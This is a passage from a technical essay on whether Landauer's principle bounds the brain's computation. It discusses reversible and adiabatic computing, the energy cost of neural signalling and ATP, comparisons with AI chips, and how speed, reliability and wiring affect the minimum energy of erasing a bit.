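Riedel replies that most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate results than for inputs and outputs, often exponentially more. For example, if the inputs are two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers, they take up 16 million bits. An ordinary computer performs a billion multiplications to multiply the matrices, and if each erases up to 512 bits, as in the array multiplier, it erases up to 5×10^11 bits. A reversible computer that erased only the inputs would erase about a thirty-thousandth of that.

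Some inputs are also hard to clear reversibly even when the answer determines them. For example, to clear two primes from memory using only their product, the machine would have to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Condon and colleagues raise this problem for "one-way" functions in general, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A machine can avoid the problem by erasing the input. For two 1,000-bit primes, that means erasing at most 2,000 bits, so the problem does little to weaken Riedel's reply.

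Riedel's side of this argument is stronger for the brain. Erasing everything that reaches both retinas would take about 2×10^-10 watts, so the need to clear old inputs cannot by itself support premise 3. Memory is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the brain exceeded the erasure ceiling by performing 7×10^21 reversible operations per second, saved one bit for each, and cleaned up every millisecond. It would have to hold 7×10^18 bits, or at least 7,000 per synapse. Checkpoints would reduce this figure, and inherently reversible operations would need no saved history.

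### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Reversible logic saves energy only on hardware that wastes little. Ordinary chips switch a wire between 0 and 1 by changing its voltage abruptly, which turns the electrical energy into heat. Adiabatic circuits change the voltage gradually and return much of the energy to the power supply for the next operation.

The energy an adiabatic circuit wastes per operation is roughly proportional to its speed. At half the speed, it wastes half as much per operation and does half as many operations per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that this suits AI because AI can divide its work among many chips. Two chips at half speed do as much as one at full speed and use half the power, though the buyer has to pay for both.

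Erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit wastes about as much energy as an ordinary switching operation, according to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such chips. This is far more than the Landauer minimum of kT ln 2, so engineers have a reason to use reversible logic long before their hardware gets near that minimum.

Erasing some bits can use less energy than avoiding every erasure, because each extra step needed to avoid an erasure wastes some energy unless the machine runs infinitely slowly. Thumann and Soloveichik worked out which schedule uses the least energy on a machine with limited memory and a fixed speed. In one of their examples, the machine has room for four checkpoints, and erasing a checkpoint uses eight times as much energy as a reversible step. The best schedule for a long program takes nine reversible steps and one erasure to advance four segments,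 which uses as much energy as 17 reversible steps. Erasing every old checkpoint would use as much as 36. If the machine runs so fast that an erasure uses less energy than a reversible step, it should erase every old checkpoint. Even an infinitely slow machine has to erase something if its program is long enough. With room for ten checkpoints, it must erase at least one every 256 segments.

DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that have built adiabatic test chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. He blames the inductors, the coils that store energy between operations, because they lose too much of it. He proposes using superconducting inductors, which could suit the small, very cold chips that control quantum computers. A high-end AI chip would need hundreds of layers of superconducting material.

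Vaire has published the most recent measurements, from a test chip called Ice River that combines reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same piece of silicon. In a test in August 2025, the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If these factors are the energy a circuit would use without recovery divided by the energy it actually used, they correspond to savings of 29 and 44 percent. Before the chip arrived, Vaire had estimated savings of 50 percent from simulations, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*.

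These results show that a chip can recycle energy, but the savings are far too small to reach the Landauer minimum. Ordinary transistor logic uses 1,000 to 10,000 times that minimum, so a 30 percent saving would still leave it at 700 times or more.

In simulations, a superconducting circuit proposed by Ray and Crutchfield swapped the two values of a bit, a NOT operation, using as little as 0.43 times kT ln 2, the minimum for erasing a bit. The bit is stored in one of two energy wells. The circuit briefly replaces them with a single bowl, lets the system swing to the other side like a pendulum, and then restores the wells, recovering most of the energy it put in. The swap takes less than about 15 nanoseconds. Unlike an adiabatic circuit, this one wouldn't save energy by running more slowly, because it has to finish before heat from its surroundings disturbs the swing. The simulated circuits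 operated at 0.4 to 1.4 kelvin, and the energy figure excludes cooling.

### Reversible processes in the brain

Paul Christiano does not think the energy needed to erase bits is enough, on its own, to bound the brain's computation. His example in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020) is a protein that multiplies a list of numbers by a large, adjustable matrix, which is a basic step in artificial neural networks. If the protein dissipated almost no energy, Landauer's principle would require the multiplication to be invertible, so that the output determined the input. But Christiano says invertible matrices of a suitable kind are just as useful for deep learning as any others. The principle therefore gives no reason to think such a protein is impossible or would be useless to a brain.

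Reversible computing in the brain would also invalidate the limit method's upper bound. Multiplying 1,000 numbers by a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes a computer about two million FLOP. If a protein did this while dissipating only kT ln 2, the method would count the event as one FLOP, even though a computer would need about two million to replace it.

An engineer might start with an ordinary program and make it reversible with Bennett's procedure. Christiano suggests that brains might instead have relied on reversible components from the start. If so, they could avoid the overheads of conversion, and those overheads would not be evidence against reversible computing in the brain.

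Christiano nevertheless considers it very unlikely that the brain relies on reversible computing. A reversible machine can't spend energy to force its parts into the state that the next step needs, as an irreversible machine can, so every physical detail that could affect the result matters. He thinks a brain that erased less than one bit per useful FLOP would be qualitatively more impressive than any other known biological machinery. He would readily bet that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP to do the work of one FLOP. Ten molecules release about 250 kT, or 360 times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. His estimate is an expert's judgement about biology and is not based on Landauer's principle.

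Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) reports Frank's suggestions for where to look for reversible processes in the brain. Frank built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s and now works at Vaire. His main candidate is chemical reactions close to equilibrium, which help keep conditions inside a cell stable. Gradual changes in the connections between neurons might also dissipate less energy per update than spikes do. Subtle chemical effects might alter how strongly the activity of different brain regions is correlated, or add useful noise.

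A reaction is close to equilibrium when it runs backwards almost as often as forwards. The energy it dissipates for each net step forward is kT times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. If it runs forwards 110 times a second and backwards 100 times, each net step dissipates 0.095 kT, about a seventh of the Landauer minimum. But those 210 reactions a second produce only ten net steps, so dissipating less energy means going slower, as in an adiabatic circuit. Splitting an ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, which corresponds to a ratio of about 70 billion to one, so the reactions it drives hardly ever run backwards.

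Such reactions could exceed the erasure ceiling only if they did a great deal of useful computation. If they used 1 percent of the brain's power and dissipated a tenth of the Landauer minimum per useful step, they could make 6.7×10^20 useful steps per second. Replacing these reactions alone would then require more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s only if a computer needed more than ten FLOP to replace each step. Frank thinks the reactions might not happen at a high rate or use much energy, which would make them less likely to exceed the ceiling.

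Frank knows of no evidence that reversible processes matter to thought, and none that rules them out. He sees nothing in biology that resembles reversible-computing engineering. Engineered reversible circuits can use inertia to carry signals quickly with little loss, whereas the brain relies on diffusion, the random spreading of molecules, which has no inertia to exploit. The mechanisms that neurons use to fire and release neurotransmitter also dissipate a lot of energy. Frank therefore considers it reasonable to assume that any reversible processes would have only a second-order effect on the computation needed to simulate the brain. He leans weakly towards thinking that a digital model of cognition could leave them out, but he is not a neuroscientist and is not confident about this.

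## How much energy the brain spends per operation

A brain that computed reversibly could perform useful operations using less than kT ln 2 (about 0.69 kT) of energy each. The hardware argument for premise 3 is that the brain's machinery is far too wasteful for this. In Carlsmith's version, a minimal useful operation in the brain probably dissipates at least kT ln 2 on average, whether or not it erases a bit. Every signalling event that neuroscientists have measured dissipates much more. The main doubt is whether those events could contain smaller operations that use less energy.

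### Energy per spike, synapse and bit

Splitting one molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the Landauer minimum. The exact amount depends on the concentrations of ATP and its breakdown products, and some of the estimates below assume as little as 15 kT.

Researchers calculate the energy a spike uses by estimating how many ions cross the membrane, how much neurotransmitter the synapses release, and how much ATP the cells need to restore both. Lennie's estimate for the human cortex, which Carlsmith uses, is 2.4×10^9 ATP molecules per spike, or 6×10^10 kT.

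Georgiev and colleagues' *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* gives a lower figure. They took the dimensions of neurons from 749 digital reconstructions and treated the membrane as a capacitor. The number of sodium ions needed to change its voltage is then

N = A × f × ΔV × C / q,

where A is the membrane's area, f the fraction of it without insulation, ΔV the change in voltage, C the capacitance per unit area and q the charge of one ion. They multiplied the result by four, because potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, and allowed one ATP for every three sodium ions pumped back out. With neurotransmitter release and incoming signals included, a spike takes 3.6×10^8 ATP molecules or 23 picojoules, about 5×10^9 kT.

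The factor of four is probably too high for mammals. With the more recent figure of 1.25, the total falls to about 14 picojoules. But at 14 picojoules per spike, the average cortical neuron could fire about 15 times a second, far more often than Carlsmith thinks it does. The same paper puts each cortical neuron's ATP power at 271 picowatts. A neuron firing once a second would then use 6×10^10 kT per spike, including the energy it uses between spikes. Carlsmith's range of 10^10 to 10^11 kT is therefore reasonable for the total energy that supports a spike.

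A spike sends signals to thousands of synapses, so energy can also be measured per signal. Sandberg reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that gives 10^-14 joules per signal, or 2.3×10^6 kT. The budget by Georgiev and colleagues implies a similar total of 4×10^6 kT. In that budget, releasing and recycling one packet of about 4,000 neurotransmitter molecules takes 23,000 ATP molecules, and pumping out the ions that then enter the receiving cell takes about 137,000.

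Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998), in *The metabolic cost of neural information*, estimated the energy per bit in the blowfly retina by comparing the energy that cells used with the amount of visual information their signals carried. Sending one bit through a chemical synapse took about 10^4 ATP molecules, or 2.5×10^5 kT. A bit in the electrical signal of a whole cell took 100 to 1,000 times as much. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002) cite the same work for a higher figure at the synapse, more than 10^5 ATP molecules per bit. Both synapse figures are far above the Landauer minimum.

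The energy per bit also depends on how active the cell is. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* divides each cell's rate of energy use by its rate of information transmission. The energy per bit fell by a factor of three to ten from dim to bright light. Much of this drop occurred because the cells use some energy even in darkness, and in brighter light that energy was spread over more bits.

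Learning uses no less energy per bit. Karbowski's *Information Thermodynamics* cites an estimate of about 5×10^6 kT for each bit that a synapse acquires. It also puts the energy used by the chemical changes behind learning at only 4 to 11 percent of what synapses use to transmit signals at low firing rates. Learning therefore takes a small share of the brain's energy even though each bit requires a lot.

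These figures would remain high under a much narrower definition of computation. Levy and Calvert assign 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex. Dividing that power among 10^15 synaptic signals a second, the top of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, would still leave 2×10^4 kT for each signal.

### Large, warm parts

Physicists also give general reasons to expect the brain to waste energy. Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that he thought it unlikely that "big, warm things" perform thermodynamically reversible computations. A synapse uses thousands of neurotransmitter molecules and hundreds of thousands of ions to send one signal. All of them interact with warm, wet surroundings, and a reversible machine would have to keep the energy of those interactions from being lost as heat.

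Kaplan's second reason is noise. A neuron makes its signals large enough to stand out from random fluctuations. A device could in principle recover the energy of a large signal, as an adiabatic circuit does, but neurons have no known way to do this. Sodium ions rush in through open channels, their energy turns into heat, and the pump has to use fresh ATP to push them back out.

Diffusion also wastes energy, because molecules that spread out gain entropy without doing any work. By the formula for a one-molecule gas, a molecule that spreads into 100 times its original volume wastes kT ln 100, or about 4.6 kT. If all 4,000 molecules in a packet of neurotransmitter did this, they would waste about 18,000 kT, not counting the ATP used to collect and repack them.

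This is good evidence about spikes and synapses, but weaker evidence about chemistry close to equilibrium, where concentrations are nearly even and diffusion wastes very little energy. Kaplan's other argument, that reversible computers are extremely hard to build, applies more widely. Michael Frank has said that practical reversible hardware would make today's best devices look as crude as chiselled stone tablets. But evolution has produced molecular machines that engineers cannot build, so the difficulty of engineering a reversible computer is only a rough guide to how hard it would be for one to evolve.

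### Comparison with AI chips

Carlsmith compares the brain with Nvidia's V100 chip, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s on 300 watts. That is 3×10^-12 joules per FLOP, or about 10^9 times the Landauer minimum at room temperature. Newer chips use less energy per FLOP. Nvidia rates its H100, from 2022, at about 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s on 700 watts, or 2.5×10^8 times the minimum per FLOP. Its B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2.25×10^15 on 1,000 watts, or 1.5×10^8 times the minimum. With 4-bit numbers, the B200 is four times as fast, which lowers the figure to about 4×10^7.

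A FLOP takes this much energy because it consists of many smaller steps and the chip has to move the numbers around. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) gives about 10^-15 joules for one bit operation in ordinary transistor logic, or 350,000 times the minimum. Ray and Crutchfield give a much lower figure of 1,000 to 10,000 times the minimum. Carlsmith's sources expected progress in conventional chips to level off between 1,000 and 100,000 times the minimum per bit erased.

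To do the work of a FLOP with less than kT ln 2 of energy, the brain would have to be tens of millions of times as efficient as a B200 using 4-bit numbers. Its known signals are far less efficient than that. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) multiplies the number of synapses by an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second and divides by 20 watts. This gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic signals per joule, so each signal uses 10^7 to 10^8 times the Landauer minimum. In a survey of 170 AI chips from 2023, most performed fewer operations per joule than the bottom of that range, but some that used 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reached or exceeded it. The comparison is rough because a synaptic signal may do more than one multiplication, but it does not suggest that the brain is vastly more efficient than the chips.

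Olin-Ammentorp also compares energy per word. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Language models on an H100 or B200 use less energy per word. This is weak evidence that the brain gets little more from each joule than the chips do, because the brain also uses some of that energy to see, move and keep the body alive. The chips also save energy by handling many users' requests at once, which the brain cannot do.

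### The most efficient processes in cells

Some processes in living cells come much closer to the Landauer minimum than synapses do. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, join amino acids in an order set by a gene. Kempes and colleagues treat this as a computation that turns a random mixture of 20 kinds of amino acid into one particular sequence. If all 20 are equally common, choosing one removes ln 20 of Shannon entropy, or 4.3 bits. The generalized Landauer bound is then

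kT ln 20 = 1.24×10^-20 joules

per amino acid, at about room temperature. Cells use four ATP molecules, or 3.17×10^-19 joules, which is 26 times the bound. Copying DNA is less efficient. Choosing one of four nucleotides takes at least kT ln 4, and cells use 12 ATP molecules, 165 times as much.

The ribosome may be even closer to the limit than this, because the calculation leaves out the entropy lost when free-floating molecules become fixed in a chain. In one version that includes part of this loss, the bound is 1.6 times higher, and the ribosome uses about 16 times the bound. Kempes and colleagues caution that the ribosome's efficiency doesn't prove evolution selected for thermodynamic efficiency, since other chemical routes to the same result might be just as efficient.

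A ribosome uses about 107 times kT ln 2 to add one amino acid, because the operation handles several bits and wastes most of its energy, so it is not a counterexample to premise 3. But it does show that cells are not always as inefficient as synapses. If neurons used molecules this efficient for thinking, 20 watts would power 6×10^19 such operations a second. Ribosomes themselves are too slow to contribute much to thought, since each adds at most about 20 amino acids a second.

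Georgiev and colleagues propose that neurons compute with single molecular events, at the Landauer limit. Ion channels, the proteins that let ions through a neuron's membrane, have voltage-sensitive parts called S4 segments, which usually carry six positive charges. In their proposal, a proton jumps between neighbouring charged sites by quantum tunnelling, and each jump is one elementary logical operation. An open channel then amplifies the result by letting ions through.

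The numerical argument is that moving one ion through 110 millivolts dissipates 5.94 times kT ln 2, which is close to the number of charges on the segment. This match depends on the choice of voltage, because the same calculation gives 3.8 at the resting potential of 70 millivolts. The energy an ion dissipates in crossing the membrane is also weak evidence of how much a proton dissipates inside the protein.

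The paper divides all the power available for spikes, 3.7 watts, by kT ln 2 to get 1.2×10^21 operations a second. But in the paper's own energy budget, that power already goes to pumping ions, releasing neurotransmitter and handling incoming signals. Even if the proposal were correct, it would be consistent with premise 3, because each operation would dissipate kT ln 2.

Another speculative proposal is that neurons store memories in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In *Cytoskeletal Signaling*, an enzyme called CaMKII writes each bit by attaching a phosphate group to a microtubule, using one ATP molecule. With 10,000 synapses per neuron and calcium signals 100 times a second, the whole brain could write 10^19 bits a second. The paper says this would take 2 percent of the brain's energy, but it assumes the brain uses 5×10^20 ATP molecules a second. At the paper's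 figure of 20 kT per molecule, that is more than 40 watts. The brain uses only 20 watts, so the share would be about 4 percent. Here too, writing a bit takes well over kT ln 2, about 29 times as much.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that the brain as a whole uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. It assumes that the brain performs 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers and erases 128 bits per operation, which would take at least 2.37 watts, and compares this with about 3 watts for computing and communication. The calculation isn't evidence that the brain is efficient, because the result depends on the assumed number of FLOP/s. With 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the minimum would be about 0.04 watts and the brain would use 80 times as much.

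### What a cheaper operation would look like

Physics allows useful operations that dissipate less than kT ln 2. Landauer's principle does not directly limit continuous, analog computation, such as that of networks that compute by settling into a low-energy state. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) analyses these networks and calculates that running one at its fastest usable speed dissipates about kT for each dimension of its widest layer.

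The limit method would give too low an answer for such a network, as it would for Christiano's imagined protein. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would dissipate about 1,000 kT. The method would convert this into about 1,400 FLOP, but a digital computer would need about two million FLOP to compute the same layer.

In the ideal network, each connection shares a tiny amount of energy with many others. Synapses do not appear to work this way, since a signal at a real synapse dissipates millions of kT. The gap is similar for learning, where the paper finds that storing each parameter takes at least a few kT, compared with Karbowski's figure of 5×10^6 kT per bit.

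Random motion is a less exotic candidate. A protein at equilibrium can switch back and forth between two shapes indefinitely with no net dissipation, because it absorbs heat from its surroundings and returns it. Simulating every switch would take many FLOP, even though the switches use no net energy. But switching at equilibrium only adds noise. A computer could probably reproduce its effect on a neuron with a few random numbers, so most of the switches would not count as useful operations.

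To affect behaviour, a low-energy molecular computation would also have to influence spikes or synapses, which use much more energy. The brain could spread that energy over many low-energy steps by amplifying only the final result. With 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic signals a second, exceeding the erasure ceiling would take at least seven million useful operations per signal. This is possible in theory, but neurons would need a mechanism for extensive computation between signals, and nobody has found one. The search has not been exhaustive, so this lack of evidence makes the hardware argument probable but not certain.

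### Ceilings counted in ATP

If every useful operation takes at least one ATP molecule, the ceiling falls well below 7×10^21. On 20 watts, at 25 kT per molecule, the brain could use at most

20 / (25 × 4.28×10^-21) ≈ 1.9×10^20 ATP molecules per second.

The actual number is probably lower because cells lose some of the energy in glucose before it reaches ATP. Lennie estimates that the cortex uses 3.4×10^21 ATP molecules a minute and accounts for 44 percent of the brain's energy use, which implies 1.3×10^20 molecules a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith rounds the ceiling to 10^20 FLOP/s, assuming one FLOP per operation. Paul Christiano bets that doing the work of one FLOP takes at least ten ATP molecules, which would lower the ceiling to about 2×10^19 FLOP/s.

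The table applies the same division to other events. Each row gives an upper bound on FLOP/s only if no useful operation uses less energy than the listed event and one FLOP can replace it.

| Event | Energy (multiples of kT ln 2) | Most events per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer minimum | 1 | 6.7×10^21 |
| One ion crossing the membrane at 110 millivolts | 5.9 | 1.1×10^21 |
| Splitting one ATP molecule | 36 | 1.9×10^20 |
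| Adding one amino acid to a protein | 107 | 6.3×10^19 |
| Splitting ten ATP molecules | 360 | 1.9×10^19 |
| Sending one bit through a blowfly synapse, at 10^4 ATP molecules | 3.6×10^5 | 1.9×10^16 |
| One signal at a synapse, Meier's figure | 3.4×10^6 | 2×10^15 |

The upper bound of one operation per ATP molecule could be too low, because the sodium pump moves five ions for each ATP molecule, three out and two in. If the passage of a single ion were a useful operation, the brain could perform up to five operations per ATP molecule, or about 10^21 a second. It seems unlikely that each ion's passage is a useful operation, since hundreds of thousands of ions contribute to one synaptic signal and a computer can add up their effect in a few steps. But energy figures cannot rule out this possibility, because it depends on how neurons work.

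Sandberg describes a similar calculation from 1989, in which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used a real signalling event. A spike in an insulated axon jumps between nodes of Ranvier, gaps in the insulation where the membrane renews the signal. Merkle took the energy of one jump to be 5×10^-15 joules, about 1.7 million times the Landauer minimum, and the brain's usable power to be 10 watts. Dividing the power by the energy per jump gives 2×10^15 jumps a second. He judged this to be roughly the number of synaptic operations a second and estimated that the brain performs 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second.

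Merkle assumed that a signal's jumps between nodes on an axon are the brain's basic operations. This makes his estimate far lower than the limit set by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A jump moves a signal without combining it with anything, so it is closer to communication than computation. His method also misses any operations elsewhere in the cell that use less energy, and a computer might need many FLOP to reproduce what a synapse does with each signal. His estimate is reasonable if signalling between neurons accounts for most of the brain's computation, but otherwise it is not an upper bound.

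### What remains of Landauer's principle

The hardware argument derives FLOP/s from energy use without counting erased bits. Carlsmith therefore concedes that it makes little direct use of Landauer's principle, and he sees no clear reason to divide by 0.69 kT instead of some other small amount of energy.

He is right that the measurements are not specific to this number. They would support a threshold of 1 kT or 10 kT almost as well, and the best-understood events would support 100,000 kT. Anyone convinced by the hardware argument therefore has reason to prefer a lower ceiling. Carlsmith thinks that even 10^20 FLOP/s is probably more than enough.

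Under Landauer's principle, any operation that erases a full bit must still dissipate at least kT ln 2, even if it happens inside a molecule that nobody has studied. The hardware argument therefore only has to rule out operations that dissipate less than this because they erase less than a bit, such as nearly reversible ones. If the threshold were one ATP molecule, the argument would also have to rule out ordinary irreversible operations that dissipate between 1 and 36 times kT ln 2, which no law of physics forbids. The ATP ceilings are lower but depend more on what biologists have already found, so the ceiling of 7×10^21 is easier to defend against unknown biology.

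## Whether speed, reliability and wiring raise the minimum cost

The erasure ceiling assumes that a brain can erase each bit using kT ln 2 of energy, the minimum that Landauer's principle allows. All working computers use far more. If physics required every fast, reliable machine to use more than this minimum, we could lower the ceiling for any possible brain without knowing how neurons compute. Physicists and AI writers have proposed that reliability, wiring, analog arithmetic, speed and circuit structure require extra energy.

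### Reliable erasure

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, argued in a post on the forum LessWrong that reliable erasure needs far more energy than kT ln 2. A memory cell has an energy barrier between its 0 and 1 states, and random heat sometimes pushes the cell over it. The chance of this falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. By Cannell's figures for room temperature, a cell with a barrier of 0.02 electron volts, close to the Landauer minimum, fails 49 percent of the time, and one with a barrier of 0.1 electron volts fails 1 percent of the time. For fast, reliable operation he uses about 1 electron volt, for which the formula gives about one failure in 2×10^16 tries at body temperature.

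One electron volt is 54 times the Landauer minimum at body temperature. If every erasure turned that much energy into heat, the brain could perform at most

20 / (1.6×10^-19) ≈ 1.2×10^20 erasures per second.

This is close to the ceiling of one operation per ATP molecule, because an electron volt is about the energy of one and a half ATP molecules.

A critic replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post on the same forum, that a device must have this energy but need not lose it. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, and the critic pointed out that it only temporarily assumes that erasing a bit dissipates all the energy that held it. Frank explains later in the paper that a device can recover some of that energy. Only kT ln 2 must become heat, however reliable the memory is.

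Experiments support the critic. The barrier that held Jun and colleagues' particle in place was about 19 times the Landauer minimum, yet the work needed for a slow erasure came close to the minimum. Cannell also says that the kT ln 2 figure holds only for infinitely slow erasure, or for erasure with a useless error rate of 50 percent. He is right about slow erasure, but an erasure that fails half the time leaves the bit as uncertain as it was before, so the minimum energy it needs is zero. By the generalized Landauer bound, the minimum is 0.64 kT for an erasure that fails 1 percent of the time and 0.69 kT, only 9 percent more, for one that never fails.

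Cannell answered that ordinary computers do not recover the energy. He cited Landauer, Frank, and the engineers Victor Zhirnov and Ralph Cavin, and said Cavin derives a smallest workable bit energy of around 1 electron volt. Conventional irreversible machines turn all of that energy into heat, and Cannell counts the brain as one of them. When another commenter objected that he often left out the restriction to conventional machines, he agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

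Some devices must dissipate more energy to be more reliable. AlMasri (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat*, analysed "thermodynamic neurons", proposed logic devices that represent 0 and 1 as different temperatures. Random fluctuations in the part that holds the output set a minimum error rate, and the energy the device must dissipate grows without limit as its error rate approaches that minimum. But a designer can lower the minimum by giving that part a larger heat capacity, so even here the energy required for a given error rate depends on the design.

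### Wires and analog signals

Cannell also proposed a minimum energy for moving information. He treats a wire as a row of tiny computers, each about a nanometre long, that copy their input to their output. If each one uses up a full bit energy, sending a bit takes 0.1 to 1 electron volts per nanometre, or 10^5 to 10^6 electron volts per millimetre. He estimates that wiring uses perhaps a watt of the brain's power. Levy and Calvert's audit gives 3.5 watts for communication in the cortex, so his estimate is plausible as a description of the brain.

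However, it is not a physical minimum. The critic gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy that set it moving can be recovered when it slows down.

Condon and colleagues give an example that shows when a relay would have to release heat. Eve sends copies of a random bit to Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate. If Alice erases her copy, no information disappears from the world, because Bob still has his. But Alice cannot use Bob's copy, so she has to release kT ln 2 of heat. A wire made of separate cells would have to release the same amount at every step if each cell cleared its old value without using its neighbour's copy, but could in principle avoid this if each cell used that copy.

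Cannell accepts that light can carry signals without this loss, but he considers optical parts too bulky for most connections on a chip and superconducting wires impractical. The critic replied that these are engineering problems and that superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Another commenter cited a design study for optical links that would use about 6,000 electron volts per bit from end to end. By Cannell's figures, such a link would use less energy than a wire once the distance exceeded 6 to 60 micrometres. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no such links, but if they are possible, physics does not require a minimum energy for each nanometre a signal travels.

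A similar argument applies to analog arithmetic. An analog signal consists of many carriers, such as ions, and if the N carriers are independent, the signal typically fluctuates by about √N. An 8-bit signal has 256 levels, and telling them apart therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, carriers. At 0.1 electron volts each, that is about 6,600 electron volts, close to Cannell's estimate of 6,000 for one 8-bit analog multiplication. On 20 watts, the brain could do at most 2×10^16 such multiplications per second. The energy needed depends heavily on precision. By the same reasoning, a 4-bit signal needs only 256 carriers and about 26 electron volts.

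The critic replies that physics does not require multiplication to be analog. A digital circuit that clears its intermediate results reversibly and discards both of its 8-bit inputs erases at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 electron volts at room temperature. Even the array multiplier, which erases up to 512 bits, needs only 9.5 electron volts at the Landauer minimum, about 1/600 of Cannell's analog figure. If the brain's noise is useful, that doesn't raise the minimum either, because a device can absorb heat when it takes a random bit from its surroundings.

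### Speed

Speed is a more serious candidate, because erasing a bit in a finite time always takes more than the minimum. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated how much more for a particle moving through a fluid, assuming that the operator has complete control of the forces on it. The least average work W needed to erase a bit in time τ satisfies

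ln 2 + V/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2V/(Dτ),

where V is the variance of the particle's position before the erasure and D is its diffusion coefficient, a measure of how fast it spreads through the fluid.

The extra work goes into overcoming drag. Pulling a particle the same distance in half the time doubles the drag, so it takes twice the energy. The limits differ by a factor of four because the best method depends on the time available. A slow erasure moves the particle all the way into the correct well, while a very fast one pushes it only half as far, just over the edge, and lets it settle afterwards. In the experiments that Proesmans and colleagues examined, the extra work was about three to six times the optimum.

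The same dependence on time appears in many other systems, according to *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024). Speed can also limit reliability. Memories with two energy levels cannot erase a bit perfectly in a finite time, so the analysis in *Optimal Finite-Time Thermodynamics of Effective Two-Level Systems* (2025) allows a small error.

The extra energy needed to erase a bit quickly depends on the size of the memory. The bead in the Lyon experiment was two micrometres wide and had to move about a micrometre. It would diffuse at about 0.2 square micrometres per second, so even an ideal erasure would take more than 20 seconds to get within 0.1 kT of the minimum energy. A protein diffuses through water at roughly 100 square micrometres per second. If it stored a bit in two positions a nanometre apart, the same formula would give about 50 nanoseconds.

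If each erasure took 0.1 kT more than the minimum energy, 20 watts would still allow 5.9×10^21 erasures per second. The brain would need about 3×10^14 of these molecules erasing bits continuously, which is within the estimated range for its number of synapses. If each erasure took a millisecond, about as long as a spike, the extra work would be only five millionths of kT, but the brain would need about 7×10^18 molecules. Nobody has found such a memory in neurons, but by this calculation the brain's speed is no reason to lower the upper bound by much.

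Erasing a bit may take a minimum amount of time. In *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (2022), Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of one quantum particle, such as an electron, in a single energy level. Their results suggest a limit of about ħ/kT, which is 2.5×10^-14 seconds at body temperature, while a spike lasts 40 billion times longer.

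Faster operation also takes more energy in simple models of neural networks. Rooke, Krotov and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory*, analysed networks of two-state neurons that recover a stored pattern from a corrupted version. They found trade-offs between wasted energy, accuracy and speed for the methods of driving the network that they studied. Networks with more complex interactions could store more patterns but needed more power to run at the same speed. The energy needed depends on the type of network and how it receives its inputs.

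### Mismatch cost and the structure of circuits

A device can also waste energy when its inputs differ from the ones it handles most efficiently. Physicists call this mismatch cost. The sliding-partition procedure, for example, is ideal for a bit that is 0 with probability 0.9. If the bits are 0 and 1 equally often, it releases 1.20 kT of heat on average, which is 0.51 kT above the minimum.

In general, if p is the actual probability of each input and q is the probability that suits the device, the mismatch cost in units of kT is

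Σ p ln(p/q) before the operation, minus the same sum after it.

For a complete erasure the second sum is zero, because the bit always ends up as 0. The energy used can be far above the minimum when inputs are very predictable. For example, a record of whether a neuron fired in a particular millisecond holds only about 0.011 bits, but a device suited to bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1 would use kT ln 2 to reset it, almost 90 times the minimum.

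The same computation can therefore have different thermodynamic costs on different hardware. Abeywardena and Draper (2026) showed this in *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* for a program that reconstructs missing parts of a transmitted message. The mismatch cost changed when they kept the program's steps the same and changed only which inputs the hardware suited best. According to *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (2018), a designer who knows a circuit's wiring and the probabilities of its inputs can in principle make the mismatch cost as small as they like. Some loss may remain even then, and *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) notes that it depends on further physical details of the device.

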